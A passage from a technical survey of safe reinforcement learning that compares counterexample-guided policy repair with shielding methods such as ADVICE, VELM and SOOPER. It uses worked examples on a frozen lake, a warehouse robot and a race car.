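In this algorithm, a counterexample is an initial state from which the policy goes on to violate the requirement. The algorithm repairs the policy through constrained optimisation, keeping the reward as high as possible while requiring the policy to behave safely when started from the counterexamples found so far. If the critic is a neural network, the optimiser can calculate how each small change to the policy affects the predicted danger. Many simulators can't provide this information.

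The repair can fail when the critic is inaccurate. If the critic wrongly predicts that a robot will stop before a wall, the optimiser detects nothing to repair, even though the robot crashes every time. A critic trained on the old policy's behaviour can also become inaccurate once the policy changes. The algorithm therefore repairs the critic and the policy together.

The repair may also never finish, because removing one set of counterexamples can create others and a continuous state space has infinitely many possible starting points. ReachECO avoids this problem because it chooses among finitely many boxes and actions. Kresse and colleagues prove that it always stops, with either a verified policy or the result "unknown".

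Boetius and Leue's paper contains no experiments, and no one seems to have published a test of the algorithm since. The results for VESPA and ReachECO show that counterexamples can guide a repair, but neither method tests whether a learned critic is accurate enough to replace simulation.

### How repair differs from online exploration

The methods use the word "counterexample" for different things and need different information:

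| Method | Counterexample | What someone must supply | Where failures happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta | One failing trajectory | A simulator and a range for each uncertain setting | In the simulator |
| Trainify | An abstract state where the requirement fails | The equations of motion and limits on the state space | In the simulator |
| Boetius and Leue | An initial state that leads to a violation | A trained policy and data for the critic | Wherever the data come from |
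| Ji and Filieri | A sub-model with a violation probability above λ | A detector for violations | In the real environment, then in simulation |

A trajectory shows what went wrong in one run, so the failure is easy to replay and correct. But one failing run can't show whether a policy's probability of failure exceeds a limit such as 20%, which is why Ji and Filieri use a sub-model instead.

Trainify's graph is more reliable than their abstract model because it includes every transition the equations allow, whereas theirs contains only transitions the agent has recorded, with averaged probabilities. But Trainify needs those equations from the start, and it needs actions to have predictable results. On the slippery lake, where the same action can have three outcomes, it would need a probabilistic extension, which Jin and colleagues leave to future work.

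### Hazards missing from the simulator

Suppose a warehouse simulator is accurate except that its designer forgot the stairwell. The simulator treats the stairwell's location as ordinary floor, so none of the robot's simulated runs ends in a fall there. Bayesian optimisation can't find the failure, because it only chooses among runs that the simulator can produce. A verifier can correctly prove that the robot is safe in the simulated warehouse, but the proof doesn't apply to the real building.

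An inaccurate simulator setting is easier to deal with than a hazard the simulator leaves out. If the designer is unsure of a pole's length, the search can include lengths between 0.4 and 0.6, as Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's does, but the designer has to know that the length matters. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta also trained a cart-and-pole policy with a penalty for violations but without the variations used in testing, and the tests found 179 failures.

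Models built from recorded data have the same limitation. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) build a graph of a policy's behaviour from a fixed dataset and check it with a probabilistic model checker. If the checker finds no violation, they search further in states that look risky or that the dataset barely covers, because the data may omit important transitions. This can reveal hazards that are missing from the data, but only if the environment they search contains them.

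They also argue that a violation in the graph proves that the policy is unsafe. This claim is too strong when the graph groups states and estimates probabilities from limited data, because grouping can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. A designer should therefore replay the failure before repairing the policy.

Ji and Filieri's agent learns in the real building, so it can discover the stairwell by falling. A designer could combine the two approaches by repairing a policy in the simulator and then using it as the starting point for online exploration. The robot would then discover mainly the hazards missing from the simulator through real accidents. It might still fall several times at each one before its Q-values changed enough to avoid it.

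## Three other ways to explore unknown dangers: ADVICE, VELM and SOOPER

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocks or replaces any whose estimated risk is too high. This can stop the agent from repeating a fatal move while its Q-values are still adjusting.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and overwrites only unsafe choices. Both require someone to first build an abstract model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still computes its shields from a complete model, although its software generates that model automatically from a simulated grid world.

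An agent that faces unknown dangers starts without a model of them. ADVICE builds its shield from recorded crashes, VELM from learned equations, and SOOPER from a cautious policy that the agent can fall back on.

### What a shield has to calculate

Ji and Filieri's model checker computes the highest probability of a violation over all policies. A shield needs the lowest one, which is the risk if the agent takes a certain action now and then behaves as safely as possible. On the two-square strip of the frozen lake, an agent at s1 can always continue with "up" and never fall in, so only the immediate risk of each action counts. The last column gives the risk if the agent instead takes the same action whenever it is at s1 and goes "right" at s0:

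| Action at s1 | Risk if the agent is careful afterwards | Risk if it repeats the action |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| down | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| left | 1/3 | 1 |
| up | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.2, a shield allows only "up", and the agent eventually reaches the goal. This check shows which actions are dangerous, whereas the check over all policies showed only that the strip was dangerous.

With a limit of 0.4, the shield allows all four actions. An agent that always chooses "left" is then certain to fall in, although no single move has a risk above 1/3. A limit on each action is therefore weaker than Ji and Filieri's limit λ on a whole attempt. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept this weakness and ignore past risk because doing so makes the shield easier to compute.

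### ADVICE: a shield learned from crashes

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, developed ADVICE for agents that start with almost as little information as Ji and Filieri's. It works with continuous states and actions:

1. The agent trains without a shield for 1,000 episodes and records every pair of state and action.
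2. ADVICE labels a pair "unsafe" if the next state was a violation. It labels a pair "safe" if the agent completed all or part of its task on that move, or if the move was the first of an episode. It discards all other pairs as inconclusive.
3. A neural network called a contrastive autoencoder learns to compress each pair to two numbers, so that every pair becomes a point on a plane. Points with the same label should lie close together and points with different labels far apart.
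4. From then on, ADVICE places each proposed action on the plane and finds the five nearest recorded points. The action goes ahead if at least K of them are safe. K starts at 4.
5. If the action fails this test, ADVICE tries a grid of alternatives and picks the one with the highest Q-value among those that pass. If none pass, the agent carries out its original action.

The arrangement in step 3 comes from the contrastive loss, which training minimizes. For two points at distance D, the loss is D² if their labels match and max(0, m − D²) if they differ, where m is a chosen margin. With m = 1, two unsafe points at distance 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, so training pulls them together. A safe and an unsafe point at the same distance have a loss of 0.75, so training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 1. Training also penalizes errors in reconstructing the original state and action from the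 two numbers, which makes the network less likely to discard everything except the label.

The labels mark only the last move before a crash as unsafe. If a car enters a bend too fast and hits a wall ten moves later, the fast entry isn't labelled unsafe, and by the tenth move every alternative in step 5 may be just as bad.

### How many crashes ADVICE needs first

The test environments come from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. A small car has to reach a goal, press the right button or drive in circles while avoiding obstacles. Its simulated lidar gives 16 numbers for each type of object, one for each of 16 directions, which makes 32 numbers in the simplest task. In most tasks the obstacles are in new places in every episode, so the car can't memorise where they are.

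Bethell and colleagues compared ADVICE with an ordinary learner, two learners with adjustable penalties, a safety critic and a table that blocks exact repeats of past mistakes. ADVICE had about 50% fewer violations than the existing safe-exploration methods. The table never blocked an action because the car never took the same action with the same 32 readings twice, even when the readings were rounded to one decimal place. Remembering each mistake works for a handful of slot machines, but a robot with sensors has to recognise situations that are similar to past ones.

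The 50% reduction in violations excludes the first 1,000 episodes, because the main comparison starts counting when ADVICE's shield switches on. In one task with randomly placed obstacles, the shielded car crashed between 50 and 58 times, apparently over 1,000 episodes. If an unshielded car crashes about twice as often, the ADVICE car would crash roughly 100 times before its shield switches on. Over 2,000 episodes, the total would then be about 150 crashes with ADVICE and 200 without it, a reduction of 25%. Over 11,000 episodes, the reduction would be about 45%. These estimates are rough, since an untrained car may crash more often than a trained one.

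The shield can also start after 500 episodes, but then it prevents fewer violations and the car reaches the goal less often. Bethell and colleagues point out that an earlier method for learning a shield needed about 10,000 episodes. Ji and Filieri's agent can begin practicing offline after 50 episodes, but its maps are much simpler.

ADVICE also made the car slower to reach its goals. In one task, the obstacles form a wall with gaps just wide enough for the car, and the shielded car learned to drive around the wall. It also often ran out of time in the task with randomly placed obstacles. When the time limit in that task was doubled, the car reached the goal more often, and its average reward was much closer to that of the other methods. Each training run with ADVICE took 12 to 24 hours, compared with three to five for the other methods.

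"Adaptive" in the title refers to K, which varies between 3 and 5. ADVICE raises K if the crash rate over the last few episodes is more than one standard deviation above the rate over a longer period. With periods of two and ten episodes, one crash is enough to raise K, because the recent rate of 0.5 exceeds the longer-period rate of 0.1 plus the standard deviation of 0.3. K usually falls again only after the crash has dropped out of the ten-episode period. In an example run, K rose after a crash in episode 1,553 and fell in episode 1,564.

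This adjustment seems to matter little. Across six combinations of short and long periods, K changed from about two to 116 times, while the average number of crashes stayed between 50 and 58, with standard deviations of 5 to 10. Most of the benefit probably comes from the learned map of safe and unsafe points.

Bethell and colleagues also prove that the probability of the shield misclassifying an action is at most exp(−γ²/(2σ²)), where γ is the smallest gap between safe and unsafe points and σ is the amount of noise. This bound is about 1.1% when γ is three times σ. The proof assumes that, apart from noise, every new point lies as far from the wrong group as the recorded points do, so it doesn't establish that this holds for an unfamiliar hazard. The test in step 4 always finds five neighbours, however far away they are, so an action beside a new kind of hazard can pass because its nearest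 neighbours happen to be safe.

The printed algorithm trains the autoencoder only once. If the car meets a new kind of hazard in episode 1,500, the crash may raise K, but it adds no unsafe point to the map. The underlying learner can still adjust its Q-values in response to the crash, as it would without a shield.

### VELM: a shield computed from learned equations

Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* presents VELM, a method in which the agent starts with different information. The user describes the safe states with linear inequalities. For a pole balancing on a cart, for example, the pole may lean by at most 0.2 radians and the cart may move at most 0.9 units from the centre. The agent knows which states are unsafe but not how its actions will change its state.

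The agent learns this from data through symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the observations. The formulas can contain the four arithmetic operations, sines, cosines, constants, and the variables for state and action. For the cart, the search found

x′ = x + 0.02 · v

where x is the position and v the velocity. This is the correct rule for a time step of 0.02 seconds. The formula for the pole's angular velocity is much longer and only approximately right.

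VELM then adds an error band. If the formula's largest error on the recorded data is ε, the model predicts that the next state will lie within ε of the formula's result. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. In the first round, a random policy acts in the real environment without a shield, and VELM fits a formula to the recorded moves.
2. A neural network learns a policy by acting in the learned model, where violations do no harm.
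3. VELM approximates this policy with a simpler controller, which has a separate linear rule for each time step. It adjusts the rules until a verification tool proves that every state the controller can reach in the model is safe.
4. The neural network acts in the real environment, but only within this verified region. If its action could lead outside, the linear controller takes over for that step.
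5. VELM updates the formula if a real move has landed outside the error band, and the next round begins.

Suppose the verified region extends to position 5 and ε is 0.3. If the network proposes an action predicted to reach 4.6, the true position is at most 4.9 and the action goes ahead. If the prediction is 4.8, the true position could be 5.1, so the shield uses the linear controller instead, which always has a suitable action because VELM has verified its whole route. This also lets the shield intervene long before an accident. In a simulated cruise-control task, it made a car brake well before the last moment at which the car's network would have reacted.

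### What the guarantee is worth while the model is wrong

Let δ be the probability that a real move lands outside the error band. Wang and Zhu prove that the agent is safe at step t with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. The guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer:

| δ | Safe at step 50, at least | Safe at step 200, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 0.001 | 95.1% | 81.9% |
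| 0.0001 | 99.5% | 98.0% |

To keep the risk below 1% for 200 steps, δ must be at most about 0.00005. (The paper prints the condition as δ < 1 − (1 − r)/exp(H) for a risk of r over H steps, which would allow almost any error in a long episode. The correct limit is 1 − (1 − r)^(1/H).)

These are worst-case figures because the bound counts every wrong prediction as a possible accident. Most wrong predictions do no harm. For example, a car that ends up half a metre from its predicted position on an empty road is still safe.

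The designer has to estimate δ. If the recorded moves and the next one were independent draws from the same distribution, the next move's error would exceed the largest of n earlier errors with probability 1/(n + 1). About 20,000 recorded moves would then be enough for a δ of 0.00005. But the proof requires δ to hold in every state and for every action, and the first data come from a random policy. A better policy soon takes the agent to states that the random one rarely reached, where the error band is unreliable.

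Suppose a car using VELM has learned to brake on dry road, with an error band of 0.1 metres, and then reaches an icy patch where it slides 3 metres further than predicted. The shield lets it drive onto the ice at full speed because the learned formula doesn't account for ice. VELM updates the model after the slide, but if it can't find a formula that describes the patch, it has to widen the error band to 3 metres for the whole map. The linear controller may then fail verification everywhere, in which case the procedure as printed would keep adjusting it forever.

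VELM's guarantee therefore covers mistakes in planning but not in the model. The shielded agent never commits a violation if the model's band always contains the true next state. Some earlier methods fail even when this condition holds. SPICE, one of the methods in the comparison, simplifies its neural model before checking an action and looks only about five steps ahead.

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated control tasks with five random seeds each. After the unshielded first round, it had almost no violations, and it had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. Its shield also intervened less often in nine of the ten tasks. These are four of them:

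| Task | Steps with intervention, VELM | Steps with intervention, SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Cruise control | 23% | 78% |
| Cart and pole | 12% | 81% |
| Molecular network | 49% | 79% |

In most tasks, VELM earned about as much reward as SAC, the learner that ignores safety. The exception was the molecular network, a task with seven state variables in which the agent starts close to the unsafe region. There the shield replaced nearly half the actions, and the reward was lower. On average, building the shield took 28% of the computing time and fitting the formulas took 9%.

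The tasks suit the method because smooth equations govern most of them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) notes that reliance on symbolic regression can limit VELM in large or highly random environments. On the frozen lake, for example, a move to the right can end in the row above or below the intended one. The error band would have to include both outcomes, and beside a hole it would show that a fall is possible but not that its probability is 1/3. Ji and Filieri's model keeps those probabilities, which are needed to check a requirement such as "at most 35%".

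### SOOPER: optimistic in simulation, cautious in reality

SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, starts with a prior policy that is already safe but earns little reward, such as one trained in a simulator with large safety margins. The environment must also return a cost for each step, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget d. SOOPER doesn't need a first round of crashes or a list of unsafe states.

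The agent learns a model of the dynamics, in practice a group of neural networks trained on the same data. Where the networks disagree, the agent is uncertain. Before each real step, SOOPER adds up three amounts:

- the cost the agent has already incurred in this episode
- the expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy
- a penalty for the uncertainty along that route

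If the sum is below d, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose d is 1, and the agent has incurred a cost of 0.5 when it comes to a narrow gap. The expected further cost is 0.3 and the uncertainty penalty is 0.4. The sum is 1.2, so the agent follows the prior policy around the obstacle. Later, data from nearby positions have reduced the penalty to 0.1. The sum is now 0.9, and the agent may enter the gap. (The example ignores discounting.)

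Unlike Tian and colleagues' RL-AR, SOOPER never averages a safe and a learned action but carries out one or the other.

The agent improves its policy in the learned model, where it can try anything. A simulated episode ends as soon as the rule above would switch to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still have earned. If that estimate is 5, a route worth 8 that stays within the budget is better than switching, but a route worth 4 isn't. In Ji and Filieri's simulations, the designer instead picks a penalty such as −1, which isn't tied to what the agent could earn by being careful.

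Simulated steps also earn a bonus for uncertainty, so the agent plans to visit places it knows little about, where the networks disagree. When it acts, the same disagreement holds it back, and the prior policy takes over before it goes too far. The data it collects on the way make the next attempt less uncertain.

### SOOPER's two guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The designer chooses δ. This guarantee is stronger than Ji and Filieri's, which covers only the final policy, but it still allows accidents. If each accident has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.2 is roughly as strict as λ = 0.2, except that costs are discounted, so later accidents count for less. At a discount factor of 0.99, an accident at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the cost.

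The second guarantee concerns regret, the reward the agent loses during training because it doesn't yet follow the best safe policy. Over N episodes the total regret is at most proportional to

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. If Γ stayed constant, the average loss per episode would shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and four times as many episodes would halve it. In fact Γ grows with N. If it grows like a power of N, the power has to be below 1/7, otherwise the bound doesn't show that the average loss disappears. This is a demanding condition, which smooth dynamics can meet and irregular ones may not.

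ActSafe, by As and colleagues, guarantees a good policy only at the end of learning, because it first explores without regard to reward. This limitation would matter to a factory that earns money while its robot learns.

Both proofs assume that the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast they change, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct. They also assume that the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the optimal policy's from every state. This is a stronger requirement than safety from the usual starting point, because the learner may hand over control in a state that the prior policy would never have reached by itself and may not handle safely.

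The neural networks in the experiments don't come with proven uncertainty estimates, so the tests matter more than usual. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued training with the right ones. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget on all five tasks. Whenever a competing method also stayed within it, SOOPER improved on the prior policy by about as much or more. The competitors included SAILR, which also falls back on a safe policy, and two standard algorithms for constrained problems that give no guarantee during learning.

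SOOPER also stayed within its budget in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and the agent sees only images. In another test, the prior policy came from 2,000,000 recorded moves instead of a simulator. SOOPER's guarantee doesn't cover any accidents during that recording.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the controls and motion tracking made its movements hard to predict. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. In five training runs with different random seeds, the car stayed within its safety budget throughout and by the end earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy. This is the only test of any of the three methods on a physical machine, and it used a small car on one course. The car returned to a starting position after every attempt, and learning without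 such resets remains an open problem for SOOPER.

### What each method needs instead of a map of the dangers

The methods all learn in an unknown environment, but different parts of it are unknown:

| Method | Which states are unsafe | Where actions lead | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Filieri | Learned by entering them | Estimated by counting | Repeated violations |
| ADVICE | Learned by entering them | No model | About 1,000 unshielded episodes |
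| VELM | Known | Learned as formulas | Suitable mathematical operations and an unshielded first round |
| SOOPER | Learned from costs | Learned by neural networks | A safe policy |

ADVICE is the only one of the three that could replace Ji and Filieri's method without new information about the dangers or a safe policy, but it also has the most accidents before it starts to help. VELM needs fewer accidents because it is given the unsafe states, and SOOPER's safe policy can prevent even the first accident. VELM would work for the warehouse robot if somebody had marked the stairwell on the map but nobody knew how the robot's wheels behaved. SOOPER would work if the robot already had a slow but safe route to the dock and sensors that reported a cost for risky positions.

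*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reverses VELM's assumptions. Its robot knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, but not which states are dangerous. Like Turchetta and colleagues' rover, it starts in a known safe area and uses its measurements to judge which nearby spots are safe.

They add an allowance for skidding. Suppose a danger level above 10 is unsafe, and the level can change by at most 2 per metre. The robot measures 4 at its current position. The level at a spot 2 metres away can't exceed 8, so that spot is safe, but the level at a spot 4 metres away could reach 12. A robot that always arrives where it intends could drive to the first spot, but one that might skid to the second has to wait until further measurements show that the second is safe too. It must also be able to return to its starting area from wherever it might end up. The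 version for continuous spaces relaxes these conditions to save computation.

This method can prevent the first accident, but only where a warning grows stronger near a danger, which isn't the case on the frozen lake.

### Blocking an action or lowering its value

With Ji and Filieri's offline practice, the agent can still take dangerous actions when it explores at random. If 10% of its moves are random, an agent that visits the square beside the stairwell 1,000 times falls about 25 times, however low a value it has learned for the fatal move. A shield that recognises the stairwell prevents all 25 falls.

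Blocking actions can make mistakes permanent, but this is less of a problem if the block depends on uncertainty. SOOPER allows a route once nearby data have made its predictions more certain, so the agent doesn't have to try a blocked action to get it unblocked. In ADVICE, lowering K can allow a few more actions, but it doesn't change the map of unsafe points.

Galesloot and colleagues tested both approaches on fixed datasets. They estimate a range for every transition probability and block an action if its risk exceeds a limit under the worst values in those ranges. The 8 × 8 frozen lake has at most 768 transitions. For 90% confidence that all the ranges are correct at once, each range extends about 0.22 either side of the estimate after 100 tries of an action, and 0.07 after 1,000. An action with a true risk of 1/3 could therefore have an estimated range from 0.11 to 0.55 after 100 tries.

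They added this shield to two existing algorithms, DUIPI and SPIBB. DUIPI lowers the value of actions with uncertain outcomes, and SPIBB copies an earlier policy wherever the data are sparse. The shield improved both when data were scarce. On the frozen lake with small datasets, the unshielded versions learned policies that led into holes and didn't reach the goal. The shielded agents didn't reach the goal either, but they almost always stayed out of the holes. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well.

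In a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the shield made an even larger difference. Each method ran 1,000 times, and for every dataset size, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. Galesloot and colleagues caution that a shield can block actions that bring a high reward at a small risk, as with the delivery robot's short route.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the approach of lowering values, because the shield was given more information, namely which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible, though not how likely they were. On the two-square strip, an agent with this information can rule out at once that "up" at s1 leads into the hole. Without it, the agent would have to try "up" to find out. After ten tries without a fall, the risk could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and ruling out a risk of 20% takes 14 such tries.

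Ji and Filieri's agent could use both approaches. After its first fall into a hole, its transition counts could supply the ranges for a shield around that hole, and it could learn from offline practice to prefer another route. Galesloot and colleagues plan to extend their shield to online learning. But their guarantee wouldn't hold for an agent that is still discovering holes, because the shield would treat undiscovered holes as ordinary ice.
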